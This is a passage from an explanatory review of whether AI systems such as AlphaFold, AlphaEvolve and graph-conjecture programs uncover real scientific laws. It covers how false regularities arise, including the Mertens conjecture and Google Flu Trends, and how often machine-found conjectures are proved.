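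Outeiral and colleagues also tried to predict how fast 79 proteins that fold in a single step do so. They measured how early in the trajectory folding began, since proteins that fold faster should start earlier. All seven programs predicted folding speed significantly worse than chain length did, and three had a significant correlation in the wrong direction. AlphaFold2's correlation of −0.23 had the right sign, but with only one trajectory per protein it was not conclusive.

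For 11 proteins, experiments had shown which parts were already folded in the folding intermediate. Only one program, EVfold, predicted this better than chance, and RoseTTAFold did significantly worse than chance. EVfold is also one of the less accurate structure predictors, so predicting the final structure more accurately did not mean predicting the folding pathway more accurately. In AlphaFold2's trajectories, roughly 30–40% of the structures along the way had overlapping atoms.

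This does not refute Roney and Ovchinnikov. If related sequences lead AlphaFold directly to a structure close to the right one, there is no reason to expect its steps to match those of a real chain as it folds. Outeiral and colleagues likewise suggest that the programs may model energy well near the final structure and poorly elsewhere. The programs also had little chance to learn about folding paths. *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* points out that experimentally determined structures of folding intermediates are lacking.

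### Errors in individual interactions

A prediction can have the right overall shape and still get the contacts between atoms wrong. Lyu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Biomolecular Energetics Learned by AlphaFold*, examined more than 3.4 million interactions in 3,939 structures from AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3. The models captured basic energetic principles but were biased toward particular arrangements of atoms. They assigned the wrong partner in nearly a third of the interactions between side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another. Repeated sampling with AlphaFold3 also did not reproduce the range of structures that proteins adopt in experiments.

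Some predictions are physically impossible. According to *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026), AlphaFold3 produced no physically valid structure for 26% of the targets in CASP15, the contest's next round. Such errors matter for drug design because how a drug molecule binds usually depends on a few precise contacts.

### Changing the input to test the physics

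A correct prediction can come from physics or from resemblance to known examples. To tell these apart, researchers change the input so that the two should give different answers. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* with CDK2, a protein that binds the negatively charged molecule ATP partly through positively charged residues. They replaced every residue that touches ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes those attractions. AlphaFold3 and three similar models still placed ATP in the same position.

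Next they replaced the same residues with phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. Some of the models moved ATP slightly, but two left it entirely in the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but a second complex that was not gave similar results for three of the four models.

Masters and colleagues then repeated the changes with AlphaFold3 on 285 complexes. More than half of the molecules that it had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. The model did respond to some extent. Among its more confident predictions, the share that put the molecule in the experimentally known position fell from 78% to 42–52% after the changes. When the researchers added methyl groups to a sugar, which weakened its attraction to the protein, AlphaFold3 gradually moved it out of the pocket.

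Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues in 200 proteins. They chose substitutions that should be as disruptive as possible, such as large polar residues in place of small water-repelling ones. With 40% of residues replaced, AlphaFold3 still predicted the original fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was 0.62, above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction.

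Predicting the same fold for a mutated protein can be correct. As a rule of thumb, natural proteins can share a structure when only 25–30% of their residues are identical. But natural selection has removed mutations that ruin a protein, whereas Feldman and colleagues chose mutations intended to ruin it. They compared each prediction with AlphaFold3's own prediction for the unchanged protein, so the test measured how sensitive the predictions were to mutations, not how accurate they were. They also found that ESMFold, a predictor that uses a language model trained only on protein sequences and needs no alignment, changed its structures much sooner. This result also shows only sensitivity, because nobody knows whether the altered structures are correct.

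Measured structures of mutated proteins avoid this problem. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared AlphaFold3's predictions with such structures and found that the predictions resembled the unmutated protein and missed the deformation caused by the mutation. For mutations with large effects, the predictions were worse than a baseline that used only the normal variation between repeated measurements of one protein.

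Other evidence suggests that resemblance to the training data matters more to accuracy than physics does. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that accuracy on complexes of proteins and small molecules depends strongly on their similarity to training examples. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) points out that predictive and design models do worse on longer proteins. The same physics applies at every length, but how often proteins appear in the training data varies with length.

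### Reading a folding landscape from the weights

All of these tests look at AlphaFold's outputs. Mehta (2026), in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, instead changed the network's weights to see what else they contain. Each weight table W in the first d blocks of the Evoformer became

$$W'=\lambda\,G_\sigma(W),$$

where $G_\sigma$ slightly averages neighboring weights and λ shrinks them all. In the main setting λ was 0.75, and shrinking accounted for over 99% of the change. Mehta also reduced the alignment so that the weights would have more influence on the result.

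The first test was on ubiquitin, a small protein whose folding researchers have studied for decades. As d increased, the predicted structure lost contacts. Mehta sorted the contacts into three groups and recorded when each group had lost half of its own. In 84 of 192 combinations of λ and σ, the weakening was strong enough for all three groups to reach that point, and the order in which they did so was still visible. The group that breaks first in chemical experiments broke first in all 84. The contacts that form the stable core lasted longest in 67 and tied for longest in the other 17.

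Random weight changes of the same total size did not have this effect. They broke the protein chain in 80% of runs, compared with 18% for Mehta's method, where the damage was usually a single stretched bond. AlphaFold2 sometimes gave a badly broken chain a pLDDT confidence score of 91 out of 100, so the score is unreliable once someone has altered the model's weights.

With moderate weakening, the variation in each residue's predicted position correlated with its mobility in a detailed physical simulation, at 0.83 to 0.89. The correlation remained between 0.66 and 0.79 after Mehta accounted for how deeply each residue lies inside the protein. But the predicted movements were about 18 times too small. The weights seem to contain information about which residues are held in place, but not how far the others move.

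Two other proteins gave less encouraging results. KaiB switches between two folds, and AlphaFold2 normally predicts only one of them. Mehta generated 71,775 structures with five separately trained versions of the model, and none had the other fold. α-Synuclein, a protein associated with Parkinson's disease, has no fixed structure, and each of the five versions produced a different set of shapes for it.

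Mehta cautions that each value of d in the ubiquitin result gives a separate prediction, not a moment in time, and that the order in which contacts break matches their stability, not the path by which they form. The result therefore addresses the second question, why the structure is stable. Ubiquitin is also among the most common proteins in the structural data, and Mehta cannot rule out that the pattern comes from memorization or from the way a deep network fails. On the third question, Mehta cites work by Chang and Perez, who ran AlphaFold2 without alignments or templates and obtained intermediates consistent with experiments. Outeiral and colleagues had tested AlphaFold2 with alignments, so its behavior without them may contain more information about folding paths.

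### Useful scores and a candidate principle

So far, researchers have mainly extracted scores from structure predictors. Nori and colleagues (2025), in *Protein Structure Predictors Implicitly Define Binding Energy Functions*, turned a predictor's confidence estimator into a measure of binding energy that worked better than the original confidence scores. *Can We Extract Physics-like Energies from Generative Protein Diffusion Models?* calculates energies from a model that predicts how two proteins fit together. When the model succeeds, these energies are lowest near the experimentally determined arrangement, and they perform at least as well as Rosetta's. AF2χ uses AlphaFold2's inner layers to predict how often a side chain adopts each of its possible positions, according to a review on PREreview.

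Scientists can use such scores to choose which molecules to make, but they still need the network to calculate them. Rosetta's energy function is less accurate at ranking decoys, but people can read and repair it. Rosetta Commons' *Using protein design experiments to guide energy-function development* (2026) reports that one version of the function packed certain atoms too tightly. Crystal structures had about 30% fewer clashes between carbon atoms in water-repelling side chains than the corresponding designs. Researchers adjusted the function, which reduced the problem. Nobody can correct AlphaFold in this way, because no known group of its weights represents the repulsion between two carbon atoms.

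Agreement with known physics is useful evidence about a model, but it adds nothing to biochemistry. For example, experiments had already shown the order in which ubiquitin's contacts break. Mehta makes one new prediction, about the range of sizes α-synuclein will have in future measurements, but it concerns a single protein.

The closest thing to a general principle comes from *FoldPAthreader*, a program for predicting folding paths. Its developers searched a database of AlphaFold's predicted structures for distant relatives of a protein and used them to build a model of the forces in folding. They conclude that the evolutionarily conserved parts of a structure tend to form first. A biochemist could test this by ranking the parts of a new protein by how conserved they are, then measuring the order in which they fold. So far the pattern is a correlation, found by comparing AlphaFold's outputs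 rather than by working out what the network computes. None of these studies has extracted a new principle of folding from AlphaFold's learned function.

### Whether proteins have short laws

No short formula will probably replace AlphaFold. Gravity acts between any two bodies according to one rule, but a protein's stability depends on thousands of weak interactions among its atoms and with the surrounding water, which largely cancel out. If the favorable contributions total 500 units of energy and the unfavorable ones total 490, the folded state is stable by only 10 units, and a 2% error in the favorable total could remove that margin. A formula that is roughly right about each interaction could therefore still predict the wrong structure. Folding also depends on temperature, acidity and other conditions.

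The short laws people have found describe average tendencies. In 1998 Plaxco, Simons and Baker reported that single-step proteins fold faster when they have a low *contact order*, which is the average distance along the chain between touching residues. If a protein had only three contacts, between residues 5 and 9, 10 and 14, and 3 and 40, the distances would be 4, 4 and 37, and the contact order would be 15. Plaxco and colleagues found that chain length was not a useful predictor of folding speed, but Outeiral and colleagues, using about six times as many proteins, found that chain length was a better predictor than contact order.

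*Protein folding* takes the opposing view. It argues that researchers should separate the question of which structures are possible for any protein from that of which one a particular sequence adopts. It reports that Banavar and colleagues derived the basic building blocks of proteins from first principles, without adjustable parameters or sequence information. If this is right, short laws may determine the available shapes, while the details of each sequence determine which one it adopts.

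AlphaFold may be a poor place to look for laws of protein folding. It learned from sequences paired with their structures, and Outeiral argues in an essay that it has mostly learned "protein genealogy", meaning how proteins resemble their evolutionary relatives. If he is right, researchers could fail to find a law of folding in its weights even though one exists.

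## How false regularities and overfit formulas arise, and how they are caught

A search can also return a false law. The examples may leave out the exceptions, or small cases may behave unlike large ones. A variable that nobody considered may explain the pattern. A program that tries enough formulas will find some that fit by chance.

A large random sample can miss rare exceptions. Suppose that one knot in a million breaks a rule. A random sample of a million knots has about a 37% chance of containing no exception, and a sample of three million has about a 5% chance. Three million successes are therefore good evidence that exceptions are rarer than one in a million, but only among knots drawn in the same way. Those knots may not include any like the twisted braids that refuted the first knot conjecture.

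### A pattern that holds up to 10¹⁶ and then fails

Small cases can mislead even when every one of them has been checked. The *Möbius function* μ(n) is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. M(x) is the sum of μ(n) for n from 1 up to x. The first ten values of μ(n) are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, so M(10) = −1. In 1897 Franz Mertens, who had computed these sums by hand up to 10,000, conjectured that |M(x)| < √x for every x above 1.

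Hurst (2026), in *Practical Computations of the Mertens Function*, recounts what happened next. Von Sterneck extended the tables to selected values up to 5 million and proposed a stronger bound, ½√x for all x above 200. It held for more than seven billion numbers, but Neubauer found a violation near 7.76 billion in 1963. Mertens's bound holds for every x up to 10¹⁶, but Odlyzko and te Riele proved in 1985 that it fails somewhere, without finding a specific counterexample. Hurst (2016), in *Computations of the Mertens Function and Improved Bounds on the Mertens Conjecture*, showed that M(x)/√x rises above 1.82 and falls below −1.82.

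Kim and Nguyen (2025), in *On counterexamples to the Mertens conjecture*, explain how the disproof works. If the conjecture were true, M(x)/√x would be close to a sum of waves,

$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt x}\approx 2\sum_{\gamma}\alpha_\gamma\cos(\gamma y-\psi_\gamma),\qquad y=\log x.$$

Each γ comes from a zero of the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the primes, and $\alpha_\gamma$ is the size of its wave. The sizes sum to infinity, so the total must exceed 1 wherever enough waves peak together. Odlyzko and te Riele found such a y with an algorithm that computes short vectors in a lattice.

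The tables were so misleading because the waves depend on y = log x, and the numbers up to 10¹⁶ cover only the values of y from 0 to 37. Kim and Nguyen proved that the first counterexample lies below about exp(1.96 × 10¹⁹), a bound with more than eight quintillion digits. This bound also casts doubt on a second pattern drawn from computed values. Kotnik and van de Lune had suggested that the peaks of |M(x)|/√x grow like ½√(log log log x). That formula gives about 0.57 at 10¹⁶ and reaches 1 only near exp(5.15 × 10²³), far beyond the new bound.

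Small cases can also make a true statement look false. *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* tested the density that Sawin and Sutherland conjectured for prime conductors. For conductors between 10,000 and 100,000, the averages lay about 0.3 below the prediction. The conjecture describes the limit as conductors grow, so this gap does not refute it.

### Formulas that match by chance

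Suppose that a program compares 2⁴⁰ formulas, about 1.1 trillion, with a constant known to 10 digits. If the values of the wrong formulas are spread evenly, one in 10¹⁰ of them agrees with the constant to 10 digits by accident. The expected number of false matches is

$$2^{40}\times 10^{-10}\approx 110.$$

With 50 digits it is about 10⁻³⁸, so practically none remain. *The Ramanujan Machine* (2019), which introduced a program that searches for formulas for constants such as e and π, similarly estimates that the probability of a random match is below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a billion candidates and more than 50 digits. *Automated Search for Conjectures on Mathematical Constants using Analysis of Integer Sequences* (2022) separates the search from the test. Its program finds a pattern in about 50 terms of a sequence, uses the pattern to calculate further terms, and compares the result with another 1,000 digits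 of the constant.

The assumption of an even spread can fail, because two different quantities may be close for a reason. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Problems in Experimental Mathematics*, give the example

$$\int_0^\infty \cos(2x)\,\cos(x)\cos(x/2)\cos(x/3)\cdots\,dx.$$

Its value agrees with π/8 in the first 41 decimal places, but the two numbers differ by about 7.4 × 10⁻⁴³. By the chance calculation, a match this close would be almost impossible among a trillion candidates.

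A related family of integrals explains the near miss. The integral of sinc(x) = sin(x)/x from 0 to infinity is π/2. It remains exactly π/2 when the integrand is multiplied by sinc(x/3), then also by sinc(x/5), and so on up to sinc(x/13), so the pattern holds for seven cases in a row. Adding the next factor, sinc(x/15), changes the value to about 0.499999999992646π. The researcher who first saw this result suspected a bug in the software, as did the company that sold it.

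Bailey and colleagues show that each integral equals π/2 times the share of a cube in which a weighted sum of the coordinates lies between −1 and 1. The coordinates run from −1 to 1, and the weights are 1/3, 1/5 and so on. The weights up to 1/13 add up to 0.955, so the sum always stays in range and the share is 1. Adding 1/15 brings the total to 1.022, and two tiny corners of the cube, about 1.5 parts in 100 billion of its volume, fall outside the range. For the cosine integral the limit is 2, and the total weight passes it only after more than fifty terms, so the corners are far smaller. Computing more digits exposes both coincidences, but only a proof can rule out a difference that first appears beyond the last digit checked.

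### Why noisy data offer no such escape

A mathematician who doubts a match can compute another thousand digits of π, but a scientist usually cannot extend a measurement this way. Averaging reduces random error only in proportion to the square root of the number of measurements, so each additional digit of precision takes a hundred times as many measurements.

Six measurements with 1% precision contain about as much information as 12 digits. Under the even-spread assumption, about one in 2⁴⁰ wrong formulas would match all six. In practice many more would, because a smooth formula that is right at one point tends to be nearly right at the next, and each adjustable constant can be tuned to fit roughly one more measurement.

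In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) calculated how much noise makes the true formula impossible to identify. They score each formula by its description length, which adds the cost of stating the formula to the cost of recording its errors. The shortest total wins. As noise grows, the true formula's advantage in accuracy shrinks, and eventually a constant wins because it is so cheap to state. For large datasets this happens when the standard deviation of the noise is about

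$$s\approx\sqrt{\frac{V N}{2\Delta+(k-1)\log N}}.$$

Here V is the variance of the true formula's values, N is the number of data points, k is the number of constants in the true formula, and Δ is how much longer the true formula's description is than a constant's. With V = 1, k = 3 and Δ = 5, the limit is about 2.3 for 100 points and 4.3 for 400. Beyond it, no method can identify the formula from the data alone. The real limit can be lower, because some other wrong formula may score better than the true one before this limit is reached.

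For one test formula with 100 data points, wrong formulas began to rank first on some datasets at a noise level of about 0.6, and they ranked first on almost all datasets above 2. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because, when noise was high, it caused nearly all of the error, so the wrong formulas predicted new data about as well as any formula could. A good score may therefore simply mean that the data are too noisy to tell the formulas apart.

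Google Flu Trends passed its first test and then failed. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and built a predictor from the 45 terms that worked best together. On held-out weeks, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. It then missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reported that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The wide search probably contributed to these errors, as did a hidden variable, the season. Many searches unrelated to flu also rise every winter, and the developers had to remove terms about high school basketball by hand.

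### The Tate–Shafarevich claim

A hidden variable can also be part of the definition of the quantity under study. In March 2026 the mathematician Dane Wachs posted the first version of *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, which asked whether murmurations depend on the Tate–Shafarevich group. This group measures how often certain equations related to a curve have real solutions and solutions modulo every whole number, but no rational ones. Write S for its size. For curves of rank 0, the full Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, or BSD for short, predicts that

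$$L(E,1)=\frac{S\,\Omega\,C}{T^2}.$$

L(E,1) is the value of the curve's L-function at 1. The real period Ω is an integral over the curve's real points, the Tamagawa product C is a whole number that depends on the primes dividing the conductor, and T is the number of rational points.

Wachs compared rank 0 curves whose conductors ranged from 10,000 to 50,000. Curves with S of at least 4 had a higher average $a_p$ than curves with S = 1 at small primes, and a lower one at primes above about 200. Randomly regrouping the curves almost never produced a difference this large (p < 0.0001). In the paper's first version, the difference remained when Wachs matched 15,132 pairs of curves with almost identical L(E,1). It also remained after Wachs restricted L(E,1) to a narrow band, limited the conductors, and treated curves with long and short periods separately. Wachs concluded that S carries information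 about the $a_p$ "not captured by any other standard BSD invariant."

These controls could not support that conclusion, because the values of S in the data had been calculated from the formula. Suppose two curves have L(E,1) = 2, Ω = 0.5 and T = 1. The formula then gives SC = 4, so one curve might have S = 1 and C = 4 while the other has S = 4 and C = 1. Any comparison of their S values is therefore also a comparison of their C values, and the first version had already reported that murmurations vary with C. Controlling for C and T as well would not help, because S would then be fixed.

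*Machine Learning Approaches to the Shafarevich-Tate Group of Elliptic Curves* (2024) had already identified a classifier's perfect score as a rediscovery of the same formula. A logistic regression trained on the other quantities in the formula distinguished curves with S = 4 from curves with S = 9 with 64% accuracy. When it was trained on the logarithms of those quantities instead, its accuracy was 100%. Taking logarithms turns the products in the formula into sums, which a linear classifier can learn.

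The current version of Wachs's paper, from October 2026, withdraws the claim about S and lists its corrections:

| Subject | First version, March 2026 | Current version, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information in S | S adds something that no other invariant captures | Withdrawn, because the other invariants determine S |
| Size of the effect | It shrinks slowly as conductors grow, as a genuine effect would | Withdrawn, because differences between random groups shrink too |
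| Zeros of the L-function | Curves with larger S have displaced zeros, which could explain the effect | The zero data reproduce, but the claim about S is withdrawn |

The new version also examines C more carefully. Giving more weight to curves with a large C lowers the average $a_p$ over much of the range. To control for L(E,1), Wachs sorted the curves into ten groups with similar values, applied the weights within each group, and recombined the groups in their original proportions. For p/N between 0.025 and 0.125, only about 13% of the change remained. Using up to 500 groups gave nearly the same result. In the reverse test, weighting by L(E,1) while controlling for C preserved 83% to 91% of the change. Most of the apparent effect of C is therefore associated with L(E,1), and Wachs cautions against interpreting the remaining 13% as a separate effect of C.

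### What each defence can miss

Researchers can control only for variables they have thought of, and the control has to be fine enough. In the first version of the paper, Wachs controlled for the period only by splitting it at the median. Within the narrow band of L(E,1), curves with S = 1 had an average period of 0.775, and those with larger S averaged 0.288. A median split reduces an imbalance that large but does not remove it.

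Searching for counterexamples can refute a conjecture outright, but the searcher needs some idea of where to look and the means to get there. Mathematicians had both in the knot case. For the Mertens conjecture, theory revealed a failure that a direct search could not find. Computing the single value M(10²⁵) took 34.6 days, and *A round of Pintz to celebrate oscillations in sums* (2025) considers even a check of all x up to 10⁸⁰ infeasible.

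Out-of-distribution tests catch patterns that belong only to the original sample, unless the new sample has the same gap, as the first knot datasets did. Likewise, the weeks held out to test Google Flu Trends included no summer pandemic.

Penalties on complexity remove formulas that owe their good fit to unnecessary terms. They don't catch short formulas that are false, such as Mertens's inequality. When the data are noisy, a penalty can also reject the true formula. In the experiments of Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues, most of the formulas that remained at the highest noise levels were trivial, such as a constant.

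Checks of units and limiting cases need no new data. For the gravitational force between two masses, the formula $Gm_1^2/r^2$ has the right units, but it fails in the limiting case $m_2=0$, where the force should vanish. A wrong formula can pass both checks, however:

$$F=\frac{2G\,m_1^2m_2^2}{(m_1^2+m_2^2)\,r^2}.$$

This formula has the units of a force, treats the two masses alike and vanishes if either is zero. It gives the correct force when the masses are equal, but only about a fifth of the true force when one mass is ten times the other, so only data on unequal masses would expose the error. In pure mathematics, most quantities have no units to check.

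Repeated training runs show whether a pattern depends on the random starting weights or on which examples the researchers held out, but they cannot detect a flaw that every run shares. The discoverers of murmurations fitted a single sine wave in every conductor range, so agreement between the ranges could not show whether one wave was enough. Repeating an analysis on new data likewise cannot detect a flaw in the definitions. In the first version, Wachs found the difference between large and small S in four overlapping ranges of conductors and counted this as stronger evidence than any single p-value. But the formula that ties S to the other invariants holds in every range, so the difference would have recurred even if S had no influence of its own.

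## How often machine-found conjectures are proved, and what proof costs

A conjecture that survives every check still needs a proof. The work on knots, Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials and murmurations led to several proofs, but these famous cases cannot show how often a machine-found pattern becomes a theorem, because researchers rarely publish failed attempts. Suppose 100 groups each train a network on a different problem and five end up with a theorem. If only those five publish, readers see five successes in five attempts, although the true rate is 5%.

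Lists of conjectures can mislead in the same way. *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) presents some conjectures by TxGraffiti, a program that proposes inequalities about graphs. Of the first five, mathematicians had proved three, and two were open. None had been refuted, but people who choose conjectures to showcase a program have little reason to include refuted ones. A meaningful proof rate requires a collection that includes the failures.

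### Graffiti's conjectures

TxGraffiti's ancestor is Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote in the mid-1980s. DeLaVina describes how it worked in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*. The program had a table with a row for each graph and a column for each invariant, such as the number of vertices or the average distance between them. It generated inequalities of forms such as I ≤ J and I ≤ J + K, and kept those that held for every graph in the table. It then deleted statements that were unlikely to be interesting. If I ≤ J and J ≤ K were on the list, it removed I ≤ K. It also dropped a statement about triangle-free graphs if the same inequality held for all the graphs in the table.

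Fajtlowicz rarely used more than 80 graphs at a time, so most conjectures started with little evidence. He checked some of them, added the counterexamples he found to the table, ran Graffiti again and published only some of the resulting conjectures. He explained, "I do not want to communicate too many true but trivial conjectures." Any success rate for Graffiti therefore applies to a list from which he had already removed some false conjectures and some easy ones.

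In *A computational attack on the conjectures of Graffiti*, Brewster, Dinneen and Faber (1995) tested about 200 of Graffiti's more than 700 published conjectures on all of the more than 12 million graphs with up to 10 vertices. They refuted 44, or about 22%. Eleven of these failed for only one graph, while conjecture 726 failed for more than 1.7 million. Six of those eleven failed for the graph with two vertices and one edge, which was missing from Graffiti's table, so adding the condition "at least three vertices" would probably repair them.

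A conjecture with few small counterexamples could still have infinitely many overall. Brewster and colleagues showed this for four conjectures that each failed for three to eight of the small graphs, by extending the counterexamples to infinite families. The roughly 150 conjectures that passed the test remained unproved unless someone had found a separate argument.

### What "open" can mean

In July 2026 an AI agent refuted Graffiti's conjecture 284, which had been open for about 30 years. Kalak reports in *Grok 4.5 helps disprove 30-year-old mathematical conjecture* that the agent, Capy, ran on xAI's Grok 4.5 and took less than ten minutes during a Slack conversation. The conjecture gives an upper bound for the smallest *dual degree* in a graph, where the dual degree of a vertex is the average number of edges at its neighbors. Capy's counterexample was the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which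 has 50 vertices with seven edges each, so every dual degree is 7, above the conjectured bound.

An exhaustive search up to 10 vertices could not have reached this graph, but graph theorists know it well. Anyone who had calculated both sides of the inequality for it could have refuted the conjecture decades earlier. Other old conjectures have been refuted quickly once somebody applied the right search. Monte Carlo methods, which are better known from game-playing programs, took seconds to refute 12 of 13 Graffiti conjectures that people had already refuted, and they also refuted one that was still open.

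True conjectures can also be easy to prove. TxGraffiti generated one about graphs in which every vertex has the same number r ≥ 1 of edges. It states that no set of vertices without edges between them is larger than the largest *matching*, a set of edges that share no vertices. *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* reports that nobody seems to have proposed this before, and that Caro, Davila and Pepper proved it. The proof can be short. Any k vertices from a set without internal edges have rk edges between them and their neighbors, and each neighbor has at most r of these edges, so there are at least k neighbors. By Hall's marriage theorem, every vertex in the set can then be paired with a different neighbor, and these pairs form a matching of the same size as the set.

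Conjecture 141 of Graffiti.pc, DeLaVina's successor to Graffiti, dates from 2005. Ferudun (2026), in *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees*, proved it in August 2026. It concerns the largest *induced tree* in a connected graph, which is the largest set of vertices that the graph's own edges connect without forming a cycle. If t is the number of vertices in this tree and g is the length of the shortest cycle, the conjecture states that

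$$t\ \ge\ \lfloor g/2\rfloor-1+\ell,$$

where ℓ is the largest number of neighbors of a single vertex that have no edges among themselves. For short cycles, a vertex together with ℓ such neighbors is already a large enough tree. For g of at least 6, Ferudun proved the stronger bound t ≥ Δ + g − 3, where Δ is the largest number of edges at any vertex.

The proof starts from a vertex with Δ neighbors. Because there are no triangles, this vertex and its neighbors form a star-shaped tree. The proof then extends the star to the largest induced tree that contains it. Since the graph has a cycle, some vertex outside the tree is connected to it, and that vertex must have at least two neighbors in the tree, because otherwise adding it would give a larger induced tree. The path in the tree between two of these neighbors forms a cycle with the outside vertex, so the path has at least g − 1 vertices.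 At most three of them can belong to the star, which has Δ + 1 vertices. The tree therefore has at least (g − 1) + (Δ + 1) − 3 vertices, which is the bound.

This argument uses no modern theory, and Ferudun does not rule out that someone had noticed it before. So a machine-made conjecture may stay open for years mainly because few people have worked on it. But some remain open despite real effort. *In Reverie Together* (2025) describes four open problems that mathematicians have worked on and that remain among the hardest to settle of the hundreds TxGraffiti has produced in ten years.

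### A batch of 330 conjectures

Hu, Douglas and colleagues, in *Graffiti3Loop*, recorded the outcome for every conjecture in one batch. Their program generates conjectures about graphs from a table of invariants and translates them automatically into the language of Lean, a proof assistant. AI agents with access to tools then tried to prove or refute 330 selected conjectures, with human guidance:

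| Outcome | Conjectures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved, with the proof checked in Lean | 17 | 5.2% |
| Refuted, with the refutation checked in Lean | 25 | 7.6% |
| Refuted by a computed counterexample | 85 | 25.8% |
| Unresolved, with no counterexample found | 203 | 61.5% |

A third of the conjectures were false. Between 5% and 67% are true, depending on how many of the unresolved ones are true. The search for counterexamples only covered graphs up to a certain size, so some of the unresolved conjectures may fail for a larger graph, as conjecture 284 did.

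### Known, new and unproved formulas for constants

The Ramanujan Machine can also rediscover known results. The 2019 paper that introduced it reported well-known formulas alongside new ones. Some of the new ones turned out to be simple to prove, and others remained unproved. A formula of the kind it finds is

$$e=3-\cfrac{1}{4-\cfrac{2}{5-\cfrac{3}{6-\cdots}}}$$

Cutting this off after zero, one, two and three steps gives 3, 11/4, 49/18 and 261/96. Each value is the start of the usual series for e plus a remainder. For example, 11/4 is (1 + 1 + 1/2) + 1/4, and 49/18 is (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6) + 1/18. By induction, the remainder after n steps is 1/((n + 1)·(n + 1)!), which shrinks to zero, so the formula is correct.

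Agreement with the program's digits makes such a formula very likely to be true, but it doesn't show whether the formula is new or how hard it will be to prove. Counting correct formulas would therefore overstate the number of new theorems.

### Sixty-seven problems for AlphaEvolve

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems and reported the failures as well as the successes. The goal in most of the problems is to find an object that is as large, small or dense as possible, such as an efficient packing. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores the object the program produces, and the higher-scoring programs become the starting points for further changes.

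AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution for most of the problems, improved on it for several, and fell short of it for others. Georgiev and colleagues think that conventional methods could have matched some of the improvements. They also mostly chose problems that suited the system, so these results cannot be used to estimate its success rate across mathematics.

Few of the constructions became general theorems. In its usual *search mode*, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that look for a good object of one size, such as a packing of 11 shapes. Mathematicians can study the object, but the program that found it is usually hard to interpret. In *generalizer mode*, a program has to work for every size and is scored on its average performance over many sizes. Georgiev and colleagues say that getting from a discovery all the way to a formal proof is possible "in rare cases", and they give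 one example.

### From a construction to a proof

The example uses arithmetic modulo a prime p. A point in three dimensions has three coordinates from 0 to p − 1, so there are p³ points. A *Kakeya set* contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how few points such a set can have.

AlphaEvolve found several constructions. One works for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Let S be the set of squares modulo p, including 0, and let g = (p − 1)/4. The construction has three parts:

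- all points (x, y, z) for which y + z + x² + g and y − z + x² + g both belong to S
- all points (0, y, z) for which y + z² belongs to S
- all points (0, y, 0)

For p = 5 the squares are 0, 1 and 4. The first part has 45 points, and the other two add only 8 because most of their points with x = 0 overlap with it or each other. The total is 53 of the 125 points.

It takes only a little algebra to show that this is a Kakeya set. A line in direction (1, a, b) consists of the points (t, at + c, bt + d) as t varies. On this line, the two quantities in the first condition are

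$$t^2+(a+b)t+(c+d+g)\quad\text{and}\quad t^2+(a-b)t+(c-d+g).$$

We can choose c and d so that the constant terms are ((a + b)/2)² and ((a − b)/2)². Both expressions are then perfect squares for every t, so the whole line lies in the first part. Similarly, the second part contains a line in each direction (0, a, 1), and the third part is a line in direction (0, 1, 0). Every direction is a multiple of one of these.

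Counting the points takes longer because of the overlaps. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived the formula

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

and a proof of it. For p = 5 the formula gives 53. The researchers compared such formulas with the actual sizes for several primes, and then used another system, AlphaProof, to turn a proof into one that Lean could check. The previous best bound had the same first two terms, followed by an unspecified multiple of p, so the gain was small.

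The automatic part of this process failed in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The formula for the size was also only approximate, so the researchers could not check it against computed sizes. They verified the proofs in four and five dimensions by hand.

For the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve proposed complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analyzing. The researchers simplified the idea by hand and found a better construction, which led to a separate paper by Terence Tao.

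FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, evolved functions of only 10 to 20 lines, which were easier to read. Its developers applied it to *cap sets*, sets of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three points lie on a line, counting modulo 3. In eight dimensions it found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. FunSearch also searched for building blocks of cap sets in many dimensions. In the code for one of these, the developers saw that the 12 coordinates fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the set unchanged. They then searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry and found larger building blocks. Neither the code nor the sets prove the maximum size of a cap set.

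### Where the cost falls

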